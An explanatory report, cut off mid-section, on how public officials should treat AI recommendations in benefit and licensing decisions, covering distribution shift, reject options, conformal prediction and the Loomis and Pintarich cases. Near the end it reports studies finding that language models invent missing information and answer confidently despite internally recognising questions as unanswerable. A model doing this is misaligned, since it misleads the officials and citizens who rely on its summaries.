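# When officials should not follow an AI recommendation, and who decides instead

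## How officials decide with AI recommendations, and three ways a case can fall outside a tool's scope

Public authorities decide case by case who receives a benefit, who may enter the country and who may run a business that needs a licence. Many now use software to prepare those decisions. The software is the tool, and its output on an individual case (a score, classification, summary or draft) is its recommendation. An official then makes the decision, or at least signs it. Some cases fall outside the tool's scope because the facts are unlike anything its builders tested, the law on the point is unsettled, or the law reserves the decision for a person.

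Published counts give a rough idea of how many AI tools governments use. Canada's first federal AI register, released in November 2025, lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed every entry and found that departments use 86% of the systems internally, for efficiency. Some of these may still influence decisions about the public, since a tool that briefs a caseworker about an applicant can count as internal. In Britain, the charity Public Law Project (*Public law litigation in the automated state*) had recorded 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making by 2025.

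### Who decides, and under what power

A version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* that predates a June 2025 amendment defines an administrative decision as one that an authorised official makes under a power from an Act of Parliament or a prerogative of the Crown, and that affects legal rights, privileges or interests. AustLII's *Challenging administrative decisions* gives the examples of stopping a benefit, refusing a visa and putting conditions on a licence.

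A decision's legal basis is the provision that gives the power to make it. That provision also sets who may use the power and how, so an official who decides without holding the power acts unlawfully, even if the decision is sensible.

Acts usually give powers to a minister or the head of a department, who could not read every application. They therefore delegate, often to quite junior officers, as Hobart Community Legal Service's *Who Makes What Decision?* explains for Tasmania. A delegate is an official formally given the power to make a decision. According to Crown Law's *Q3*, guidance from the New Zealand government's legal office, most statutes require delegations to be in writing. A power may be delegated to a named person or to whoever holds a certain post, and the original decision-maker stays responsible for the delegate's decisions.

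A caseworker collects the facts, deals with the applicant and prepares the file. In some offices the caseworker is also the delegate and signs the decision, while in others the file goes to someone else to sign. Applicants may never learn whether their caseworker also signed the decision.

Someone who disagrees with the result can ask the same office to reconsider, complain to an ombudsman, or seek one of two kinds of review. In merits review, a second official or a tribunal reconsiders the whole case and can replace the decision. In judicial review, a court considers only whether the decision was lawful. The Welsh Government's *Making good decisions* (2021) lists the usual grounds, including that the decision was outside the authority's powers, that the authority delegated unlawfully, and that it failed to give required reasons. If the claimant wins, the court may quash the decision, and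 the authority usually has to decide again. Parliament can widen or narrow merits review, but judicial review is harder to remove, at least in Australia, where the constitution protects what the High Court has called an "entrenched minimum provision of judicial review" (Office of Parliamentary Counsel, *Instructor Guidance Note—Administrative decisions*, 2025).

### What kind of tool it is

The word "AI" covers software with very little in common. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) sorts public-sector systems into five classes, separating systems only where the difference affects something like a citizen's ability to contest a decision. It also reviews influential research on the subject and finds that the conclusions of 41% of the papers were more general than the system under study could support. Three broad types are enough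 to spot cases that do not suit a tool.

**Some tools follow written rules.** Programmers turn the law or the office's policy into code, and the code applies it the same way every time. Florida, Texas and California have run benefit eligibility platforms of this type. Rystrøm and colleagues report that when these platforms failed, the cause was typically a wrongly coded rule or a policy distorted in the coding. A correctly coded rule can also produce a bad result. For example, a rule that refuses anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment is clear, but it may refuse women on maternity leave.

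**Models that learn from past decisions or records** find patterns in old files and apply them to new ones, rather than following a rule that someone wrote. Some of these models can be inspected. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a screening tool scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse or neglect, and auditors can see which variables raise a score. Other models are so complex that even experts can only test them by entering cases and checking the results.

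**Language models.** A supplier trains the model on a very large body of general text, and the authority adapts it, often just by instructing it in ordinary language, to summarise a file or draft a letter. The authority can usually see little of the training. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that it may be tempted to trust the supplier's general test scores instead of testing the model on the authority's own work. They give the example of New York City's MyCity chatbot, which wrongly told businesses that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

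A summary can shape a decision as much as a score can, because the official may read the summary instead of the file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) concerns language models and child-welfare case documents, and concludes that the models alone do not replicate how caseworkers decide. Caseworkers revisit a case, discuss it and follow set procedures that make the result defensible. Newer models that read better would not obviously close that gap, since much of it lies in the procedure.

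Some systems go further and carry out a series of steps by themselves across several databases. Rystrøm and colleagues treat these "agentic" systems as a separate class, still at an early stage in government. When such a system is used, someone needs to check at every step whether it is advising or deciding.

### Advising and deciding

A tool is advisory if an official still has to decide after seeing its output, and it makes the decision itself if the output takes effect on the person without an official's involvement. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* distinguishes partial from full automation in roughly this way. Its partial category is broad and includes scores, summaries, intermediate findings, and recommendations to approve or deny a benefit. The directive's safeguards apply to all of these, even though an officer makes the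 final decision. They do not apply to a program that only applies a plain statutory criterion, such as a minimum age of 18.

The Government of Canada's consultation paper *Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments* proposed dropping the word "recommend" from the directive's scope clause. It said the "distinction between recommending and making a decision is not clear" and that the old wording had left departments confused about when the directive applied.

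The distinction between systems that decide and tools that only recommend has legal consequences. In Australia, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) says that a system that itself makes an administrative decision under legislation needs express authority in that legislation. The legislation must also name a human being, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility. The note sets no such requirement for a tool that only recommends. For those tools, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025) says that where an authorised person must exercise the final judgement, the system should expressly tell that person so. Such a notice is easy to provide, but it may not change what a busy official does.

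The law is less settled in other countries. SCL's *Law Commission announces fourteenth programme of reform* reports that England and Wales have no specific legal framework for automated decisions by the state, and that it is unresolved whether a public body may lawfully use such a system for a given statutory task. The New Zealand Law Commission's *Law Commission to review automated decision-making by government* (2026) reports that New Zealand also has no overarching law.

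### A rent-support office

The examples that follow use a small fictional office. Under its Act, the director must grant rent support to any tenant whose yearly income is below 20,000 and must refuse all others, except in cases of hardship. In those cases, the director may grant support to a tenant above the limit after weighing the tenant's own circumstances. The director has delegated the ordinary income decisions to caseworkers but has kept the hardship power.

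The office has trained a model on 50,000 past decisions. The model takes in an application and its supporting documents and recommends "grant" or "refuse". A caseworker reads the recommendation and signs.

The difficulty is in working out the number from payslips, bank statements and half-completed forms, since comparing it with 20,000 needs no machine learning. The model has learned how caseworkers used to do this, which is not quite the same as what the Act requires. If they failed for years to deduct some allowance, the model will tend not to deduct it either.

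By the Canadian guide's test this is partial automation. It is also a tool that advises, provided the caseworker really does decide.

### Three kinds of out-of-scope case

An out-of-scope case is one on which an official should not rely on the tool's recommendation. It can arise in three ways.

| Kind of case | What puts it out of scope | Example from the rent-support office |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar case | The facts, population or purpose differ, in a way that matters, from those for which the office built and tested the tool | A fisherman earns 9,000 in one month and nothing in the next three. The 50,000 files contain only steady wages and pensions |
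| New legal question | The law in force when the office built the tool did not settle the point, or a later change has reopened it | Parliament creates an energy grant for all tenants, and no provision settles whether it counts as income |
| Decision beyond the tool's legal authority | The law reserves the decision for a person, or no provision allows software to make it | A tenant with an income of 21,500 asks the director to use the hardship power |

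The fisherman's case is an example of what machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is now used for. Canadian policy applies a similar idea to whole systems. A department that uses an existing tool for a different client population or a different service must assess it again as a new system.

The energy grant causes a different problem, which can affect even a tenant with a typical payslip. For tools that follow written rules, the Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends tagging each rule with the section of the Act behind it, so that staff can find and change the rule when the section changes. The rent-support model has no single rule for income that staff could edit. It learned how to treat income from patterns across 50,000 files, all of them older than the grant.

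Even if the model could predict the director's answer to the hardship request nine times out of ten, the Act would still require a person to weigh this tenant's circumstances. Lawyers call this discretion, and an office that signed off whatever the model predicted would risk fettering it, that is, binding itself in advance. Because an official signs, the model formally decides nothing, but the signature may be all the official contributes. In this office, the caseworker's signature has a further defect because the caseworker does not hold the hardship power.

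One application can raise all of these problems. Suppose the fisherman made 19,600 from his boat over the year and received an energy grant of 700. If the grant counts as income, his total rises from below the limit to 20,300, which is above it. He asks on his form for hardship support if the office counts the grant against him. Training the model on a few thousand fishermen would help with his uneven earnings, but it would not settle whether the grant counts. A court ruling on the grant would not resolve the hardship request.

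Rarity is a poor guide to whether a case is out of scope. The case of a tenant aged 101 with a pension of 11,000 is probably in scope, even if none of the 50,000 files concerns anybody over 100, because age plays no part in the Act's test and the files include thousands of pensions. However, if the office gave the model each applicant's age as an input, an age far beyond any in the files might distort the output. Judging whether a case is in scope therefore requires knowing something about the tool as well as the case. Common cases can also be out of scope. Every tenant receives the energy grant, and all of those cases are out of scope until somebody settles how to treat it.

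When a case is out of scope, officials have no good reason to rely on the recommendation, whether or not it turns out to be right. The model may give the right answer on the energy grant by luck. It may also misread a payslip in the simplest wage case, but that case is in scope, and testing on similar cases can measure errors of that kind.

The model returns "grant" or "refuse" for the fisherman just as it does for a clerk on a steady wage, so how does an office that works this way recognise that his case is out of scope? Once someone has recognised it, who takes the final decision, which settles his legal position?

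## Cases unlike those the tool was built and tested on

None of the 50,000 files used to build the rent-support model resembles the fisherman's. Each case consists of x, everything the model receives about it (the form and its documents, turned into numbers), and y, the correct outcome ("grant" or "refuse"). Statisticians compare the distribution of the old cases, p, with the distribution of the cases now arriving, q, and call a difference between them distribution shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three pure forms of shift, each of which could occur at the rent-support office.

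| Form of shift | What changes | What stays the same | At the rent-support office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The inputs: q(x) ≠ p(x) | The outcome for a given input: q(y given x) = p(y given x) | A fishing port joins the scheme, and files with uneven earnings become common |
| Prior probability shift | The frequency of outcomes: q(y) ≠ p(y) | What the files look like for each outcome: q(x given y) = p(x given y) | A large employer closes, and the share of applicants who qualify rises from 60% to 80% |
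| Concept shift | The relation between inputs and outcomes: q(y given x) ≠ p(y given x) | The inputs: q(x) = p(x) | Many tenants take second jobs that the form does not ask about, so the same payslips now go with a higher income |

The fishing port can cause errors even though the Act treats any given file exactly as before, because the model could learn the link between files and outcomes only where it had files to learn from. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) gives the mathematical reason. Probability theory fixes the chance of "grant" for a given x only if x had some probability of occurring among the old files. Otherwise, any value is consistent with the data. Two models could therefore give the same answers on all 50,000 files and opposite answers for the fisherman, and no further study of those files would show which was right. The right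 answer is in the Act, which the model does not use.

According to *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026), older theorems that put an upper limit on a model's error after a shift have the same gap. Their term for the change in the relation between inputs and outcomes has no definite value where the old and new inputs do not overlap.

The closed employer has a milder effect, which the office can correct with arithmetic. Suppose the model gives a muddled file a 70% chance of "grant", which was accurate when 60% of applicants qualified, but now 80% qualify. The odds of qualifying among all applicants have risen from 1.5 (60 to 40) to 4 (80 to 20), a factor of 2.67. The odds for this file rise by the same factor, from 2.33 (70 to 30) to 6.2, which is a probability of 86%. The office can make this correction only if it knows the new rate, and to find that out somebody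 has to decide a sample of new cases carefully by hand.

Second jobs are harder to notice because they don't change the distribution of incoming files (q(x) = p(x)). A monitor that looks only at those files can't detect the change, so someone has to compare the tool's recommendations with correct outcomes. A change in the law can also make recommendations wrong without changing the files.

Tables of records seem especially prone to this form. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts them with photographs, where mostly the pictures change and people almost anywhere give the same picture the same label. In tables, the relation between inputs and outcomes often changes because the table leaves out variables that matter. The paper examines 7,650 shifts from one place to another in three real datasets. Research on the subject is fairly new. *Benchmarking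 Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reported that shift in tables had received little attention, although banks and hospitals use such data widely.

These definitions all describe populations, but a caseworker has one file. One fisherman among thousands of applicants barely changes any distribution. For a single case, it is useful to ask whether the old files contain enough cases that resemble it in the ways that affect the answer.

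### Facts that no field records

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). An equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight. Then his doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would now disregard the equation. It has no term for broken legs because they are rare and none appeared in the cases used to build it. An ordinary person can still take the injury into account because they know what a broken leg generally makes difficult.

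Suppose a tenant applies for rent support, and her payslips add up to 22,000 for the year, which is above the limit. Her employer went bankrupt and never paid the last four months, so she actually received about 14,700. The form has no field for unpaid wages, but she mentions them to the caseworker on the telephone. The model receives the same data for her as for a neighbour whose employer paid in full, and it recommends "refuse" for both.

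A case can therefore be out of scope even if its file looks familiar. The office could add a field for unpaid wages once it learned of the problem, but it could not list every fact that might matter. If a recession bankrupts many employers, this tenant's problem becomes a concept shift, because the same payslips then correspond to lower incomes across the whole population.

*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), a Supreme Court of Wisconsin judgment, includes guidance from the state's Department of Corrections predicting that its staff would disagree with a risk-scoring tool in about 10% of cases, because of circumstances "to which the assessment is not sensitive". The judgment does not explain where the 10% comes from, and a prediction that staff will disagree does not show that they disagree in the right cases. How well people spot facts the tool omits is a separate empirical question.

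### A score used for a purpose nobody tested

Suppose the rent-support office's fraud team asks for the model's output and starts investigating every tenant with a strong "refuse". The tenants, files and software haven't changed, so p and q may be identical. But the office trained the model to estimate whether a tenant qualifies, and the fraud team wants to know whether a tenant has lied. A high earner who filled in the form honestly would also get a strong "refuse" and be investigated.

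*Loomis* concerned a tool used for a purpose other than the one it was designed for. Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The background report for his sentencing included scores from COMPAS, which the company Northpointe had designed to help corrections staff place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. COMPAS rates the risks of misconduct before trial, any reoffending and violent reoffending on scales from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

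The same report said that the scores were not intended to decide how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison. The trial judge still cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when ruling out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to a total of eleven years, six of them in confinement. A defence expert later testified that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

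The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence. It allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to use them to determine whether to imprison someone or for how long, and not as the determining factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Finally, every background report with a COMPAS score must carry five cautions:

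- Northpointe treats the method as a trade secret, so nobody outside can see how it weighs the factors.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have asked whether the scores wrongly place a disproportionate share of minority offenders in the high-risk group.
- No study had yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need regular adjustment as populations change.
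- Northpointe developed COMPAS for corrections departments, not for sentencing.

A judge can learn from these warnings that the score may be wrong for the defendant in front of her, but not in which direction or by how much, so she has no basis for correcting an eight to a six. She can ignore the score or give it somewhat less weight, but if she gives it less weight, nobody else can check how much less.

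The trial judge in Loomis's case said that the score had only corroborated the other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. The Supreme Court accepted this, even though the trial judge had not known of the cautions. Cautions are unnecessary if a score has no effect on the sentence, but if it has some effect, they leave the judge to guess how much it should have.

The justices themselves were uneasy about this. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately that a judge may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. That is a real legal distinction, but it is easier to observe in a written judgment than in one's own thinking. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS either. It had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how the tool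 worked, got few answers, and then refused to accept a brief from Northpointe, even though, she wrote, "the court needed all the help it could get."

A local study could give judges something usable in place of at least one caution. A judge who knew what share of Wisconsin defendants with a score of eight went on to reoffend could weigh that number. The court said the caution should change once such a study existed. Results from elsewhere are a poor substitute. The court cited a New York study that found satisfactory accuracy and a 2007 California review that found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among that state's prisoners. A later California study found that the general scale met the conventional standard and the violence scale did not.

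More testing would not make a risk tool suitable for setting the length of a sentence, because sentences are also meant to punish and deter, and a forecast of risk has no bearing on how much punishment somebody deserves. The court called this use "a poor fit". The court's prohibitions are more useful than its cautions because a judge can obey them without understanding the software. But the court still let judges use the score when deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, which in practice is close to deciding whether to send the offender to prison.

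### When a model should withhold its recommendation

A model can refer a case to a person instead of making a recommendation, and in 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when it should. Suppose that a wrong recommendation carries a penalty of 1, a right one carries none, and a referral carries a penalty of c. If m is the probability of the outcome that the model considers most likely, recommending that outcome carries an average penalty of 1 − m. The model should therefore recommend it only when 1 − m is no greater than c, which means that m must be at least 1 − c.

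*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example in which the penalty for referring a case is 0.2. With two outcomes, the model recommends "grant" if the probability of "grant" is above 0.8, recommends "refuse" if it is below 0.2, and refers the case if it is in between. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same recommendation, so the model's probabilities need to be accurate only near the thresholds. If the penalty is above 0.5, the rule never refers a case, because the more likely of two outcomes always has a probability of at least 0.5.

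An office can adjust the costs. If wrongly refusing a poor tenant is three times as bad as wrongly granting support, the expected cost of refusing is 3 times the probability of "grant". With a referral cost of 0.2, the model should then recommend refusal only when that probability is below 0.067. The referral cost can also vary from case to case, as it can in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a tenant facing eviction next week loses more by waiting than one who applied early.

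Two numbers then describe how the tool performs: its coverage (the share of cases on which it makes a recommendation) and its error rate on those cases. Raising the threshold usually lowers both. Suppose the rent-support model covers 8,500 of 10,000 cases and gets 255 of them wrong, an error rate of 3%. That average could hide a much higher error rate for some tenants. If 200 of the 8,500 tenants are self-employed and the model gets 60 of their cases wrong, the error rate is 30% for them and 2.3% for everyone else.

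Chow's rule works if the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often it is right. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) explains that when a calibrated model gives an outcome a probability of 0.60, a prediction of that outcome has a 40% chance of being wrong. Chow assumed that the true probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), later researchers found that his rule performs badly when the estimates contain significant errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different outcomes.

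Those estimates are least trustworthy in unfamiliar cases. Suppose the rent-support model turns income into a probability with a common formula, in which the logarithm of the odds of "grant" equals 20,000 minus the estimated yearly income, divided by 2,000. An income of 19,000 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, which is suitably close to even. Now the fisherman sends in his payslip for a month in which he earned 9,000. Because all the old files had steady wages, the model has learned to multiply one month's income by twelve, and it estimates 108,000. The logarithm of the odds is then −44, so the model recommends "refuse" with near-total certainty, and the recommendation passes Chow's rule at any threshold an office would use.

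Neural networks can fail in the same way as simple formulas. *CCD* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2019 finding that a common type of neural network grows more confident as its inputs move away from the data it learned from.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a file is

The office can measure how far a new file lies from the old ones instead of relying on the model's confidence. A simple method averages the distance to the ten most similar old files. Another, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the file is from the centre of the old files, allowing for how much each feature varies and which features vary together. The office flags any file whose distance exceeds a threshold. The fisherman's earnings would stand out if the data recorded them month by month.

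Distance is a flawed measure because it counts every difference between files, relevant or not. The 101-year-old pensioner's file is far from the others only because of age. Distance can also miss a difference that matters. It shows no gap between the tenant with the unpaid wages and her neighbour.

Large tests of such methods on tables are recent. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,446 datasets, compared with 57 in the previous standard collection. It separates 790 datasets whose anomalies mean something in the real world from 856 whose outliers are merely statistical. The separation is useful because an office wants to find the first kind and leave people like the 101-year-old alone.

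Ordinary tests overstate how well detectors will do in a benefits office, because most applicants there are new. Wu and colleagues examined this using 14 tables in which each row belongs to a unit such as a person, place or period. They removed all rows with one category of outcome from the examples given to the model. A good detector should flag rows from the missing category and accept ordinary rows, including those from people it has no earlier data on. At the rent-support office, it would accept a new tenant with a normal wage and flag a disability claim sent to the wrong scheme.

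The score for each of the 17 detectors is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen row of the unknown kind as more unusual than a randomly chosen ordinary row. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Score when the people tested also appear in the examples | Score when all the people tested are new |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 67.6% | 56.6% |
| Distance to the nearest examples | 78.6% | 74.2% |
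| Mahalanobis distance inside the model's internal representation | 85.6% | 73.6% |
| Context-Calibrated Detection, the method of Wu and colleagues | 86.5% | 81.8% |

With new people, the model's confidence was barely better than chance at separating cases of an unknown kind from ordinary ones. On one table, of recorded gestures, its median confidence was 0.98 for ordinary rows from familiar people, 0.51 for ordinary rows from new people, and 0.76 for the unknown kind. An office that referred the least confident cases there would have referred ordinary cases from new people and kept those of the unknown kind. On four of the 14 tables, the score for confidence fell below 24%, which means the model was usually more confident about the unknown kind than about ordinary cases.

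The method that did best leaves one group of people out of the examples, scores their ordinary cases using everyone else's, and records how strange they look. The detector can then allow for how strange a normal case looks when it comes from a new person. The method also combines three distances with the model's confidence, giving less weight to a distance that changes a lot when the person is new. An office could try the same thing by leaving out one district at a time.

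The results still call for some caution, partly because the researchers tested their own method on their own benchmark. The method also scored 48.8% on its worst table, no better than chance. When they hid the second-smallest category instead of the smallest, its average dropped to 68.9%. At a setting that gets 95% of one kind of row right, it gets about half of the other kind wrong. The tables cover subjects such as forest cover and dementia, so an authority would have to repeat the test on its own files before relying on any of these figures.

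### What a good detector would catch

Suppose the rent-support office's detector does better than any of this. The office receives 10,000 applications, of which 200 are out of scope. The detector catches 90% of the 200 out-of-scope applications and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

| | Out of scope | In scope | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 980 | 1,160 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 8,820 | 8,840 |
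| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of the 1,160 flagged cases, 180 (15.5%) are out of scope, so more than five in six are ordinary cases. The detector is still useful, because out-of-scope cases make up 2% of all applications but only 0.2% of those it doesn't flag. However, caseworkers get no warning about the 20 out-of-scope cases it misses.

The hit rate is low mostly because out-of-scope cases are rare. If there were 20 of them instead of 200, the same detector would flag 1,016 cases, of which only 18, or 1.8%, would be out of scope. A stricter setting might catch 60% of the 200 and flag 2% of the other cases. It would flag only 316 cases, 38% of them out of scope, but it would miss 80 out-of-scope cases. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and how much staff time the office has.

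Omitted facts make the 90% hard to reach. Suppose that in 50 of the 200 cases, as in the case of the tenant with the bankrupt employer, the file shows nothing unusual. The detector would flag these at the same rate as ordinary files, so it would catch about five. Even if it caught all the other 150, it would catch 155 of the 200, or 77.5%.

The office may not learn this from its own tests, because it can measure the catch rate only on cases that someone has already recognised as out of scope. Those cases are probably easier to spot than the rest.

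### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction appeals to public authorities because it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It checks an existing model against past cases with known correct answers. Suppose an office has 999 such cases that it did not use for training, and accepts a 5% chance of error.

For each of the 999 cases, the office records 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct outcome, so a high number means the model did badly. The office sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the 950th, which might be 0.70. For a new application, it then keeps every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.30 (1 minus 0.70). If the model gives "grant" 0.85 and "refuse" 0.15, only "grant" remains, and the tool recommends it. If the split is 0.6 to 0.4, both remain and the case goes to a person.

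The guarantee is that the correct outcome will be among those kept at least 95% of the time. If the new case is the same sort of case as the 999, its number is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 places in the combined list, so it has a 95% chance of falling in the first 950. This holds for any model, but a poor one will keep both outcomes more often.

"The same sort of case" means that the cases are exchangeable, so shuffling their order would not change the probabilities. That condition fails when a fishing port joins the scheme after the office has chosen its 999 cases. The guarantee then gives no figure for the port's cases, which are the ones the office is most worried about.

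Even when exchangeability holds, the 95% is an average over all cases. If fishermen make up 1% of applicants, the tool could keep the correct outcome for only 20% of them and still reach 95% overall by keeping it for about 96% of everyone else. The error rate among recommendations can also exceed 5%. If both outcomes remain in 2,000 of 10,000 cases, those cases cannot be errors, so all 500 permitted errors can fall among the other 8,000, an error rate of 6.25%.

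The office could calibrate separately for each group and get a guarantee for each. But it would need enough correctly decided fishermen's cases, and with those, fishermen would no longer be so unfamiliar. Leaving groups out, as Wu and colleagues do, still assumes similarity, because it treats future groups as resembling those already in the data.

### Learning when to defer to an official

Chow's rule uses the same penalty for every referral or a penalty that somebody sets by hand. But a referral is worth more when the official is likely to get the case right. Methods for learning to defer estimate that likelihood from records of how officials performed. They refer a case when the model's expected error is greater than the official's expected error plus a penalty for using the official's time.

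Suppose an official's time costs 0.05, and officials are wrong in 15% of cases overall, so that an average referral costs 0.2.

| Kind of file | Model's error rate | Officials' error rate | Chow's rule with a cost of 0.2 | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-completed forms | 25% | 30% | Refer, since 0.25 is above 0.20 | Recommend, since 0.25 is below 0.35 |
| Business accounts | 15% | 2% | Recommend, since 0.15 is below 0.20 | Refer, since 0.15 is above 0.07 |

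This improvement is sensible where the records exist, but the rent-support office doesn't have them. Its only record of the correct outcome is the 50,000 old decisions, all made by caseworkers. Judged against their own decisions, caseworkers have an error rate of zero, so the method would refer far too many cases. The office would need a separate panel to decide a sample of files again from scratch.

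The estimates also go out of date, because they describe the officials who worked there at the time and the cases they had. A new kind of case is new to this calculation as well as to the tool. The method may learn that officials do well on some kinds of file because they phone the tenant, but it cannot identify which tenants have something to tell them.

### Language models that answer when they should not

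The problem takes another form with a language model that summarises files. It can write anything, including "the file does not show this tenant's income", but it may fail to write that when the income is missing.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no proper answer. Some of these lack necessary information, some rest on a false premise, and some concern facts that have changed since the model's training. The researchers made unanswerable versions of mathematics and science problems by deleting the background and leaving only the final question. They counted a response as an abstention if it declined to answer, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was missing. Another language model classified the responses, and its classifications matched human ones 88% of the time on a sample.

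The models recognised nearly all of the questions in one set about things nobody knows, but almost none of those that called for abstention in MediQ, a medical set. Larger models in the same family did hardly any better than smaller ones. Additional training in step-by-step reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even though it improved answers to solvable problems. Models with this training often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their working. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that models' internal processing distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems, but their answers did not reflect the distinction.

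Training may explain part of this. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through its training stages and found that the models abstained less often in the stage that rewards answers a program can verify as correct. That stage gives no reward for saying that a question has no answer.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may well do better, so the figures do not measure what an authority can buy today. But they show that higher scores on ordinary questions are no evidence that a model is better at abstaining. On questions whose answers had changed since training, the more accurate models abstained less, which is worrying for an office whose rules change every year.

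When the models did abstain, they were usually right to. A summary that marks the income as unclear therefore deserves the caseworker's attention, but an income stated without any doubt is weak evidence that the file contained one. A carefully written instruction to the model improved abstention somewhat. For known gaps, the office can also use an ordinary program to check for all twelve months of payslips before the language model writes anything. The tenant with the bankrupt employer would pass that check, since she has all twelve.

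## Decisions the law does not allow the tool to make

Suppose the rent-support office fixed the problems described so far, so that the model handles uneven earnings, the form asks about unpaid wages, and a panel of experienced caseworkers agrees with 99% of the recommendations. The office still could not use some of those recommendations, because a public authority may do only what the law authorizes it to do, however accurate its answers are. A private landlord, by contrast, may choose tenants by any method the law does not forbid.

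A tool may lack the legal authority to make a decision for three separate reasons. First, the law may have no provision that lets software decide, or it may require a person to have reached a conclusion. Second, the law may require someone to judge the individual case. Third, the rule in the software may differ from the rule in the Act. Parliament can fix the first two problems by changing the law, and the office can fix the third by changing the software, but more training data of the same kind will not fix any of them.

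### A letter that nobody had decided to send

Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest, and the request went to an officer called Celantano, who had the power to agree. In December 2014, after speaking to Pintarich, Celantano keyed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter stated that the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015, and described this as a "payout figure" that included interest. Celantano did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich showed it to his bank, borrowed the money and paid on time. The tax office later maintained that it had never decided to cancel the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only part of it.

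In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They accepted that Pintarich's reading of the letter was the natural one. But they held that a decision to cancel interest needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had concluded that Pintarich could have more time to pay. He had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much. The letter therefore did not reflect an actual decision to cancel the interest.

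Justice Duncan Kerr dissented. He agreed that decisions usually involve those two elements, but thought this might soon be "an artefact of the past", since departments already relied on automated systems to make decisions in bulk. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices, and whether outsiders would understand the act as a decision. On that test the letter was a decision, even if a mistaken one. Kerr compared it to a letter that an officer dictates, a typist gets wrong and the officer signs unread. He thought an authority should not be able to disown such a letter because of what its officer privately had in mind.

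The majority conceded that the result might seem unfair, but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted this because officials now depend so much on software, and his argument seems stronger. The ruling does not make every automated decision in Australia void, because the majority called its test a general statement that might not fit every issue. Parliament can also avoid the problem by passing a law that treats a computer's output as an official's decision. By 2024, Australian Acts contained 46 provisions that let a computer decide, according to Brennan, Sacher and Santow's (2026) submission to the Australian Senate, *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*.

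If the rent-support office sent out the model's letters with no caseworker involved, and no such provision existed, a letter granting support might not count as a decision under the majority's test. A tenant who had signed a lease relying on it might then be in Pintarich's position. In his case, a requirement that sounds like a protection for the citizen let the authority go back on its word. If the letter refused support, the tenant's application might remain undecided, whereas Kerr's approach would at least give her a decision to challenge.

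When a caseworker signs each letter, it is unclear how much thought the law requires before signing. The trial judge in Pintarich's case looked for deliberation, assessment or analysis of the request itself. Celantano had done none, so the appeal judges did not have to decide how much would be enough. A caseworker who signs 200 recommendations an hour has an average of 18 seconds for each, and the case does not settle whether that is enough.

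### Three national limits on full automation

Other countries have tried to specify in advance which decisions software may make alone. Their rules apply alongside Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's general limit on solely automated decisions.

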